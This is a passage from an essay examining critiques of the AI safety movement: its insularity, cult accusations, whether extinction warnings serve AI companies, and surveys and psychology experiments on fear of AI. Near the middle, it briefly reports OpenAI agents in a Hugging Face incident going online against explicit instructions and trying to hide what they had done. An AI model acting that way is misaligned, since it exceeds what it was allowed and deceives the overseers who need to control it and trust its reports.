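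The same habits can keep a mistake from being noticed. If everyone trusts a respected member's argument, nobody may check it. Students who find *Superintelligence* unconvincing tend to stop coming to the reading group, so the group agrees more and more even though nobody has changed their mind. In the post *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a member of the community worries about students who skim the readings, notice that they are confused, and accept the conclusion anyway.

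Forecasting shows how much this could matter. Suppose that *n* equally accurate forecasters estimate the chance of an AI takeover, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If the forecasters have all read the same books and *r* is 0.5, the average of a hundred estimates is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. Nobody knows the true value of *r* for people in AI safety, but the higher it is, the less reason outsiders have to be impressed that so many of them agree.

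In 2022 one competition offered $20,000 for short arguments that AI safety is important, which rewarded people for making an existing belief more persuasive. The Future Fund offered prizes that year for work that would change its own opinions about AI. That is a much better use of prize money, although the fund still decided which criticisms deserved to win.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only this community, so they can't say whether it is more closed than others. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) compares who writes with whom across more than 6,000 papers. It finds that researchers in AI safety mostly write with each other, but so do researchers in AI ethics, the field that produced many of the movement's critics. Only a few people connect the two fields. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety has also broadened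 since the first criticisms and now includes more work on governance and on how whole systems fail.

### What would make it a cult?

Some critics think the community is worse than insular. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) argues that the technology industry is "in thrall to an AI cult". She identifies the cult with the TESCREAL movements and links it to the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic school of thought. She says believers expect to create all-knowing machines, hope to merge with them, and want a world in which most people are superfluous. She used to think debating "kooks" was a waste of time, but changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power". Her main example is Elon Musk.

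Maréchal has good reasons to worry about how much power Musk has, and they would hold even if he belonged to no cult. Her argument is mostly about people who can't wait for superintelligence, so we can learn little from it about people who dread it. The movements also don't look much like a single creed in power. On 16 September 2026, the day before her essay appeared, an X account linked to the US Department of War announced that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", as Dhruv Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)*. A month later, in a conservative Catholic magazine, Eric Sammons (2026) attacked the bundle as "an ape of Catholicism" in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*.

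Strange beliefs alone don't make a group a cult. Many ordinary churchgoers expect the world to end, and people don't generally consider them cult members. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied indoctrination in Communist China, looked instead at how a group treats its members, for example whether it controls what they hear and puts its doctrine above their own experience. Similar questions for AI safety are whether people in the field can contradict their leaders, read the field's critics, and leave without losing everything.

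Some of the evidence is worrying, such as LessWrong's long ban on discussing Roko's Basilisk. In the personal essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Ian Duncan (2026) accuses the rationalist community of having incubated abusive experiments and race science. Leaving can be hard for someone whose job, grant and friends all come from the same small world. Ozzie Gooen thinks that the main funder treats its relationship with effective altruists as transactional, whereas many effective altruists see their movement as "some kind of holy-ish venture" among people who will look after each other (*Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*).

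But members also often argue with each other in public, and Duncan devotes part of his essay to dissenters. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked researchers in the field whether their community had made any big mistakes, and cults don't usually encourage that question. Yudkowsky has repudiated his 1998 beliefs. Cremer and Torres left and became prominent critics. Torres has since received death threats, which would count against the movement if its leaders had encouraged them, but Brennan says that no major or minor thinker in these movements supports harassment.

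The charge therefore fits some groups within the rationalist community better than it fits a field of 1,100 people. Sociologists could test the charge further by following researchers who decide that a takeover is unlikely and say so. If these researchers keep their jobs and friends, the field is behaving like an ordinary intellectual movement. If they usually lose both, outsiders should give much less weight to the agreement of those who stay.

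## Do extinction warnings serve the AI companies?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the AI industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. He also thought his colleagues could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

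Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

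Coxon had also written, "This is not a marketing stunt," but plenty of people thought it was. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that the British socialist writer Richard Seymour called the risk "100 percent bullshit" on X and said the industry had spent more than a decade making such claims "as a PR game".

Critics who say the warnings serve the AI companies usually mean that the warnings advertise the product, distract the public from the harm AI does now, or persuade governments to pass rules that suit the companies. A company could gain in one of these ways and lose in another. For example, a warning that impresses investors might also persuade a legislature to ban the product.

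### Does fear sell AI?

Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" applies to critics who repeat a company's inflated claims about its technology as a threat. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) applies a similar idea to warnings from inside the industry. A manager who hears that AI could kill everyone may conclude that it can also do routine office work. Merchant calls this "doom marketing" and counts investors and governments among the intended customers.

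Calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that it is false, because the term only fits warnings that exaggerate. Someone who calls Coxon's post criti-hype already assumes that AI is less powerful than Coxon thinks. But even a true warning could advertise a product, so it is worth testing whether these warnings do.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) shows that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger of AI long before he had any AI to sell. This is evidence against the claim that company leaders invented the danger to sell their products. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that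 he hoped to get them to cooperate.

So Amodei didn't make up his fear to sell Anthropic's products. But we can't infer from this why Anthropic talks about the danger now, since a founder may discover that an old and sincere worry also appeals to investors.

Many people also keep warning once they have nothing to sell, which we wouldn't expect if the warnings were a sales tactic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander says that Coxon probably gave up millions too, but that figure is doubtful. Citing a social media post, Tenbarge (2026) writes in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. If that is right, he mostly gave up shares he hadn't earned yet, though they could still be worth a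 lot.

Some people who sell AI say they aren't worried about extinction. One is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Hubinger's post would also be poor advertising. A company that wanted to sell AI through fear would say that AI is dangerous but that its own staff know how to control it. Hubinger said that his company doesn't know how to control superintelligence, which would be unlikely to reassure a bank choosing between suppliers.

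The warnings could still help sales without anyone intending it. Researchers could test this by comparing how Anthropic's new customers and investment changed after Coxon's resignation with how they changed at companies whose staff had said nothing. The critics haven't made that comparison. Without it, the companies' growth is weak evidence that the warnings help sales, because the companies have also been releasing much better products.

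Some opponents of the AI industry think that explaining extinction warnings as advertising misses too much. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer worry about far-right politics and an AI jobs crisis, among other things. They call dismissing everything as hype "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on.

### Worried people with nothing to sell

Alexander's main reply to the critics is that experts outside the big companies are as concerned as those inside. His best evidence is a series of surveys.

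In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked, in different wordings, about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. Depending on the wording, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of those who answered put the chance above 10 percent.

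That doesn't mean the typical researcher expects disaster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which borrows the most general version of the question, reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is so much higher because some gave very large numbers.

Alexander cites a later wave of the survey, from 2024, which covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted the field to give safety research more priority.

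Worried researchers may be keener than others to answer a questionnaire about the future of AI, so Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce and measure this bias. Even if some of it remains, the surveys make it very hard to believe that only people who own shares in AI companies are concerned. Alexander makes the stronger claim that outsiders are just as concerned as insiders, but he doesn't give separate figures for the two groups, so the surveys don't quite establish it. He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger.

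A professor who says that AI could end the world makes her field sound important, which might help her get grants. That is a reason to examine her estimate, but her grants don't benefit OpenAI.

Concern has spread beyond AI researchers. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of humans losing control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. The respondents weren't selling chatbots, though a count of dozens doesn't show how common the opinion is among officials.

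Phillips, writing from the left, lists regulators among those who worry about advanced AI. One of them is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system. His warning supports Phillips's more modest conclusion, that AI could be far more dangerous than its critics admit, but not a forecast of extinction.

### Does one fear crowd out another?

Other critics focus more on what everyone else overlooks than on what the companies gain. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that talk of apocalypse misdirects opposition and regulation. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the extinction thesis an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry has imposed its story on the public and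 set the terms of the debate.

Ball's history is doubtful, because he mentions Bostrom and Stephen Hawking as earlier sources of the same warning, and neither worked for an AI company. He has a better point about the press, which asked surprisingly little about what qualified Coxon and Hubinger to predict extinction. People who train a model know a lot about how it behaves, but not necessarily whether an army or a power grid could withstand it.

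If extinction warnings distract people, those who read them should become less worried about AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about harm it does now, such as discrimination, or about its benefits.

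The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harm. Participants were still much more worried about immediate harm than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that worry about extinction displaces ordinary readers' worry about immediate harm.

But reading some headlines differs from living through weeks of news coverage. Participants can also say that every danger worries them a great deal, whereas legislators and funders have limited time and money and must choose which dangers to address. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments therefore can't show whether the warnings change what legislators or funders do. To find out, researchers would have to examine hearings and grants and check whether work on discrimination or surveillance shrank after a prominent warning.

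In their analysis of the distraction argument, Swoboda and colleagues observed that money can go to both existential risk and present harms. A grant for existential risk is a distraction only if the donor took the money from work on present harms, or would probably have spent it there otherwise. Many of the donors who paid for AI safety's growth were already interested in existential risk, so they might never have funded a study of biased hiring software.

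Even if extinction warnings did draw attention away from present harms, that would be a mistake only if present harms deserved it more. A doctor is right to leave a patient with a sprained wrist to treat one having a heart attack. To show that the public is focusing on the wrong danger, critics need to argue that extinction is unlikely, so they can't use the distraction argument to avoid the technical debate.

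Experts asked to consider both kinds of danger don't seem to choose between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five risks they rated most severe for the next five years included dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks, false information and the centralisation of power. They thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that period if things went on as usual. ("Catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction.) However, the organisers gave the experts all 24 risks to rate, so the results may not apply to newspaper editors, who work without such a list.

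El Louadi lists three "direct, observable consequences" of extinction talk: governments and funders misallocate resources, big companies gain immunity from regulation by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid a future apocalypse. He offers no measurements of these effects. His technical case for dismissing the danger also became outdated quickly. In November 2025 he argued that human teams had conceived every major advance in AI architecture, but by the following summer the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research.

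The public doesn't look paralysed. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, and people have many reasons for wanting AI to slow down, so the warnings may not explain these results. But Americans who had accepted the harm as justified would presumably have answered differently.

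Merchant doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone, and he too accuses the industry of doom marketing. But he thinks Coxon's warning may strengthen the movement against the AI companies. He suggests that it spread further than earlier warnings partly because the public already knew about data centres, lost jobs and the companies' behaviour. If so, present harms made people readier to listen to a warning about extinction, and each concern strengthens the other.

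### Baptists and bootleggers

Alexander says the most popular theory about the warnings concerns *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets the government to regulate in the industry's own interest. If AI is terribly dangerous, perhaps only a few large, well-connected companies should have permission to build it.

Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of this argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because it closed down their legal competitors. In AI, according to Andreessen, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and free software. He thinks the bootleggers often get what they want.

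Andreessen's comparison doesn't require Coxon or Hubinger to be lying. It implies that the leading AI companies, as bootleggers, should prefer licences to limits on how powerful anyone's AI may be. Suppose that a licence to build AI costs $50 million a year in lawyers and paperwork. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford that, but a start-up with $20 million would have to close. A limit on power would instead help the leading companies' rivals, because the leaders would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up.

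Some of OpenAI's record is consistent with self-interest. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The following year, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened OpenAI and spared most start-ups. An executive seeking protection from competitors could have taken both positions, but so could one who believed that the bill was badly written or that Washington should make the rules instead of California.

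The proposals of 2026 fit less well with the claim that extinction warnings serve the AI companies. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to be able to slow down the most advanced AI development, which is their own employers' work.

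A suspicious reader could argue that an agreed slowdown would save the leading companies a fortune. Each of them buys enormous numbers of chips because the others do, and an agreement would let them all spend less, much as a cartel lets its members stop cutting prices. Whether they would benefit overall depends on which companies were slowed, so critics of regulatory capture ought to ask about that. The leaders would lose their lead if governments slowed only them, but they might do very well if governments froze the whole industry in its current order.

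So far the warnings haven't won the companies much protection in Washington. After Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". By contrast, Phillips reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the country has a strict safety regime. No company hoping to profit from regulation would want that. Trump's refusal doesn't prove that nobody attempted regulatory capture, since such attempts can fail.

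People can believe AI is dangerous without trusting the companies that build it. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that managing them will require confronting the industry's concentrated power.

### How a sincere belief can serve an interest

A week after calling AI risk a PR game, Seymour wrote in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that he doesn't doubt the good faith of people like Coxon and Hubinger. He thinks they are confused about the word "goal". In his view, a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and researchers who ascribe a goal to it are only describing what it regularly does. They then forget this and treat the goal as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

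But a thermostat keeps a room warm without wanting to, and the takeover argument requires only a system that reliably finds and carries out effective plans. According to Phillips, OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident went onto the internet against explicit instructions and tried to hide what they had done. People can disagree about whether the agents really had a goal, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in either way.

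Seymour then explains why people keep building something they think has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. "The risk is the justification," he writes. They sincerely believe that if conscientious people don't build it, somebody worse will, and this belief is very convenient for their employers.

An extinction warning can be sincere and also benefit the company that issues it. A dentist may sincerely believe that everyone should have a check-up twice a year, and she also earns her living from check-ups. That benefit is a consequence of her belief, but it doesn't explain why she holds it.

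In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster set out the conditions for explaining a pattern of behaviour by its benefit to a group. The behaviour must cause the benefit without anybody intending it or the group recognising the connection. Most importantly, the benefit must then help to keep the behaviour going, through a chain of causes that passes through the group. Elster complained that social scientists often found a benefit and assumed the other conditions held.

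Such chains do exist. Suppose some bakers open early out of habit. They earn more and open new branches with the same hours, while bakers who open late go out of business. After some years most bakeries open early *because* it is profitable, even if no baker has ever thought about it.

A critic of the AI companies could propose a similar chain. The companies attract people who think AI is enormously important. Some decide nobody should be building it, and they leave, as Coxon did. Those who think it is dangerous but safer in their own hands stay, get promoted and choose the next recruits. Investors give more money to founders who say the stakes are immense, so those founders' companies grow and hire more people like them. After some years, a company could be full of people who sincerely hold beliefs that serve its interests, though nobody planned this.

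This selection seems quite likely to happen, but it doesn't explain the fear. Coxon and Hubinger both think that AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to leave. Anthropic benefits instead from the further belief that a careful company should build dangerous AI before a careless one does, and selection within the company would help that belief survive. The fear also survives among professors and former employees, whom no AI company hires or promotes for having it.

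Researchers could test this explanation by asking recruits what they believe before they start work and again two years later. If the explanation is right, people who stay should be much more confident than people who leave that their own company makes the world safer, while both groups may be about equally afraid of AI. If the companies' success instead depends on the fear itself, companies whose leaders play down the danger should have more trouble raising money. LeCun plays down the danger and doesn't seem to have more trouble raising money.

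### Who profits from calling it a hoax?

Coxon's critics have interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) studied the attacks on AI safety that followed Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that had helped spread the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had long been in use, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

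Many of the loudest accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the White House or the AI industry. They included the political group Leading the Future and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political advocacy against AI regulation. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world are "a HOAX". Johnston concludes that the attackers are running a well-funded campaign in their own interest, which is what they accuse the safety movement of doing.

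Andreessen's story about Baptists and bootleggers also applies to his own side. Some people oppose AI regulation because they sincerely believe it would slow medical progress or let China take the lead. Others own shares in companies that would have to obey the rules.

Johnston has shown that people with an interest in the outcome joined the attacks, but not that they coordinated. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by late September, and anyone who already disliked the safety movement had a reason to say so that week, so the attacks would have risen together even without a plan. Johnston also searched for attacks without collecting a comparable set of posts supporting Coxon. If those posts rose just as suddenly and came just as often from people paid by safety donors, the pattern would look less sinister. And he found that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily,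 including a few on the left who think the warnings are industry hype.

Johnston also has a side in this dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns to make them keep their safety promises. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also spread the message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. His affiliation is a good reason to check how he chose his accounts, but it doesn't change who funds Leading the Future.

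It would be easier to show that money drives the backlash than that it drives the warnings, because a paid campaign involves no hidden feedback. Someone chooses the message and pays people to spread it. Bank records, contracts or a former employee could reveal this, and if the money stopped, most of the posts would probably stop too.

Even then, the argument about liability law would need an answer. Luccioni and LaCroix, who are not allies of the AI industry, made much the same argument about the Hugging Face incident, and it doesn't become weaker because a lobbyist repeats it.

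## Who fears AI, and what predicts the fear?

Researchers can't document unconscious motives the way they can document a campaign's funding, but they can look for the effects of those motives. If the fear of AI expresses another worry, such as one about work or death, people with more of that worry should fear AI more, and their fear should rise and fall with it.

Few of the many studies that seem relevant measure the fear that the critics want to explain. A person can dread a lifelike robot, feel uneasy about AI at work, or believe that AI could cause human extinction, and each of these is possible without the other two. The table lists predictions drawn from five readings and what researchers have measured so far.

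| Reading | Prediction | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Economic anxiety | People with insecure jobs fear AI most | Fear of robots, AI and unfamiliar technology |
| Fear of death | A frightening machine affects people as a reminder of death does | Reactions to pictures of robots |
| Apocalyptic belief | People who expect the world to end fear AI more | Perception of global risks, including technological ones |
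| Male status anxiety | Men fear AI more than women do | Fear of technology, support for AI and pessimism about it |
| Western culture | Westerners fear AI more than other people do | General feelings about AI and robots |

None of these measures isolates the belief that AI could take over or wipe people out.

### How worried are people?

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys of Americans' views on AI, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer.

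A person could give any of those answers without thinking about extinction. Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that did ask about human survival, in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten it. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists an older poll in which 44 percent were worried about an existential threat. The polls may have worded the question differently, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much opinion has changed. People can also be "somewhat concerned" about an outcome they consider unlikely. The typical AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey, who thought such an outcome unlikely, could honestly have given that answer.

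Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. The share rose to 52 percent in 2023, in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT, and has changed little since. Fear of death and men's anxiety about their status presumably didn't grow by a third in that year, so AI itself seems to have set off the rise, whatever makes some people more susceptible than others. If an old anxiety had moved to AI, as a critic could argue, people's fear of its previous object should have fallen at about the same time.

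Party politics also seems to matter. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by GovAI, an AI policy research group, Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did. By September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The parties may not have switched positions, since someone can support a technology and still take its risks seriously. But if they have, the change would be hard to explain by a lifelong disposition such as dread of death.

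### Fear of losing a job

The sociologist Paul McClure partly tested the economic reading with a national random survey of 1,541 Americans that predates ChatGPT. He classed people as "technophobes" if they feared robots, AI and technology they didn't understand. They were more likely than other people to fear unemployment and financial insecurity and to report anxiety-related mental health problems. His university's student newspaper, The Baylor Lariat, reports that women, non-white minorities and less educated people were the most afraid of technology.

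McClure, however, asked whether fear of technology worsens fear of unemployment. The economic reading depends on the reverse, that fear of unemployment increases fear of technology, and a one-time survey can't show which fear came first. His category of technophobes also combines several fears, and a person could qualify without having heard of the takeover argument.

Newer polls show that the economic worry is now common. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten Americans told Gallup and Bentley University that AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and only 6 percent expected more jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities. Because most people share this expectation, it can't explain much about why only some of them fear a takeover. Age differences fit the economic reading better.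 Nearly half of adults under 30, who have most of their careers ahead of them, told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall.

But Americans are more worried for society than for themselves. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40 percent called generative AI very or extremely risky for society, and only 23 percent said the same about the risk to themselves. If people's own job insecurity were behind their unease, one would expect the personal risk to loom larger. (People tend to think that misfortunes happen to others, which may account for some of the gap.)

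### Why a correlation doesn't show displacement

Suppose a better survey found that people who worry about their jobs are also much more afraid of an AI takeover. They might have displaced one fear onto the other, but there are more ordinary explanations.

Some people worry more than others about everything. If a general tendency to worry correlated at 0.5 with fear for one's job and at 0.5 with fear of a takeover, those two fears would correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if neither affected the other. McClure's technophobes reported more anxiety, so this explanation is plausible. Reasoning may also connect the two fears. An accountant who has watched a machine do her work will probably raise her estimate of what machines can do, and the takeover argument depends on that estimate.

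Displacement also predicts something these explanations don't. It is supposed to move a feeling away from its real object, so someone who has displaced a fear about work should report little fear about work. McClure's technophobes reported fears about both technology and work, though they may have been confused about how the two were connected.

The best evidence for displacement would come from people who dread an AI takeover but say they aren't worried about work, even though their jobs are insecure by some outside measure, such as layoffs at their employer. Researchers could question them again after they had found secure jobs. If the dread had faded without their learning anything new about AI, displacement would be a good explanation.

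National trends can't replace such a study. Our World in Data (2026) charts two regular YouGov surveys, one on whether workers worry that their own jobs will be automated and one on whether Americans expect robots to surpass human intelligence. Even if both measures rose together, the people who became more worried about their jobs might not be the ones who came to expect smarter robots.

### Death and the android

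Experimenters have tested the link between machines and death more directly, using *terror management theory*. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it from Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death* (1973). They think people control their fear of dying by believing in a worldview that gives life order and permanence, and feeling that they live up to it. If so, people who have been reminded of death but are no longer consciously thinking about it should become warmer towards anyone who supports their worldview and colder towards anyone who threatens it.

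In *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus* (2005), the roboticist Karl MacDorman used this prediction to ask why very humanlike robots seem uncanny. He recruited 63 volunteers from an online gaming site. About half saw a photograph of an android's head and upper torso, and the rest saw one of a young woman. They all then looked at three dull pictures and answered memory questions, to give any thoughts of death time to fade. Finally, they judged two politicians and two foreign students, one who praised the volunteers' country and one who criticised it.

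The student who praised the country won by 22 votes to 9 among people who had seen the android, but tied 16 to 16 among people who had seen the woman. The politician with the more charismatic speech lost in both groups, though by a smaller margin in the android group. Across all the questions, the android group showed more of the expected favouritism, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3.5 percent of the time.

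MacDorman also tested for thoughts of death by asking people to complete word fragments such as COFF–, which could become "coffee" or "coffin". The android group produced an average of 1.75 death-related words and the other group 1.23, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.096). The difference was clearer for words such as "creepy" and "weird".

MacDorman acknowledges that he tested only one picture, and it was an odd choice for studying the fear of machines. The android had been switched off and disconnected from the rest of its body, so its eyes were sunken and rolled upwards. Several participants thought it looked dead, though one objected that it "never has been alive, so it cannot be dead." A photograph of a corpse might have had the same effect.

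Koschate, Potter and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Uncanny Valley*, suggest that MacDorman missed the thoughts of death because he measured them at the wrong moment. In terror management theory, people at first suppress a conscious reminder of death, so its effects appear only after a delay, whereas the effects of an unconscious reminder fade quickly. This is possible, but it lets researchers explain away a failed result unless they say in advance which kind of reminder the robot is.

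Koschate and colleagues showed 95 people a photograph of one of three robots for thirty seconds, then immediately gave them word fragments to complete. Out of a possible six death-related words, people who saw Jules, a very humanlike head, produced 3.97 on average, while those who saw Pepper, which has a cartoonish face, produced 1.00. The difference is 4.17 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. I find it hard to believe that a photograph could separate two groups so completely. The results also don't follow a neat pattern, because ASIMO, whose head looks like a helmet with a visor, prompted more death-related words than the friendlier Pepper.

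In a second experiment, 44 people told Jules a happy story and a sad one. Jules seemed less uncanny, and prompted fewer thoughts of death, when it smiled or looked sad at the right moments than when it only blinked. This supports the link between death and *humanlike* robots. But in another researcher's study, elderly people in institutions who watched a video of a care robot that didn't look human had no more thoughts of death, or anxiety about death, than people who watched a human carer.

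Personality is also associated with how eerie people find androids. MacDorman and Entezari (2015), in *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, tested nine traits in at least 489 people who watched videos of androids. The traits associated with greater eeriness included neuroticism and a dislike of reminders that humans are animals. The dislike of such reminders fits the theory about death, but the link with neuroticism may only mean that nervous people are more easily unsettled.

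These experiments are about faces, but a superintelligence might not have a face. To test whether the death reading applies to the takeover argument, researchers would have to remind only some participants of death, then ask all of them how likely they think a takeover is.

### Expecting the end of the world

If the fear of AI is an old religious fear in a new form, people who expect the world to end should feel it most. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied such people in *End of world beliefs are common*. They surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, according to the UBC press release *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in their national American sample believed the world would end within their lifetime.

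Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end of the world was near. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Billet's team suspected that the details mattered more. They also asked whether people or God would cause the end, how much control a person has over it, and whether it is something to fear or welcome.

Particle.news' *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America* reports that Americans who thought the end of the world was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risks and supported more drastic action against them. This held for economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks.

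Apocalyptic belief goes with fear of technology, as the religious reading predicts, but it also goes with fear of war and environmental damage, so it can't explain why someone singles out AI. Fear of AI could also lead to apocalyptic belief. A person who became convinced by the takeover argument last year would now tell Billet that the end is near and that humans will cause it, even if she had never believed this before. Researchers would need to measure people's beliefs about the end of the world before they encounter the argument, then see who accepts it.

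Billet told DW that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. This complicates the argument of critics who trace the fear of AI to religious stories of tribulation and paradise. If Billet is right, people who expect paradise after the tribulation should be calmer than those who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expect nothing good to follow.

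### Do men worry more?

In the general public, women worry about AI more than men do. Steven Pinker's claim that stories of AI catastrophe project male psychology implies the opposite, as does the related idea that clever men dread losing their status. Women were among the most fearful in McClure's data, and men supported AI development more than women did in the GovAI survey. With age, education, income and several other factors held equal, the gap between men and women was 0.17 on the survey's scale of support. Programming experience made a larger difference, 0.30.

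GovAI's figures don't suggest that high-status people feel threatened either. Americans with a college degree supported AI more than those with no college education, and people who earned over $100,000 supported it more than the poorest group. But the survey dates from 2018, when few people with degrees thought a machine might do their jobs.

The status theory was always mainly about prominent men, and some evidence about them supports it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 491 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-running interview show, for what guests said about the risks and effects of AI. After allowing for profession and date, the odds of a pessimistic rather than neutral conclusion were about 44 percent lower for women than for men. The women were more often neutral, but not more optimistic than the men.

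Status anxiety could produce that difference, but so could Fridman's choice of guests, if the men he invites are more likely than the women to be famous for their warnings. The figure also covers every topic from deepfakes to unemployment. A better test would compare men and women who do the same work and know the same amount about AI, and ask them how much they mind being outperformed.

### The worried West

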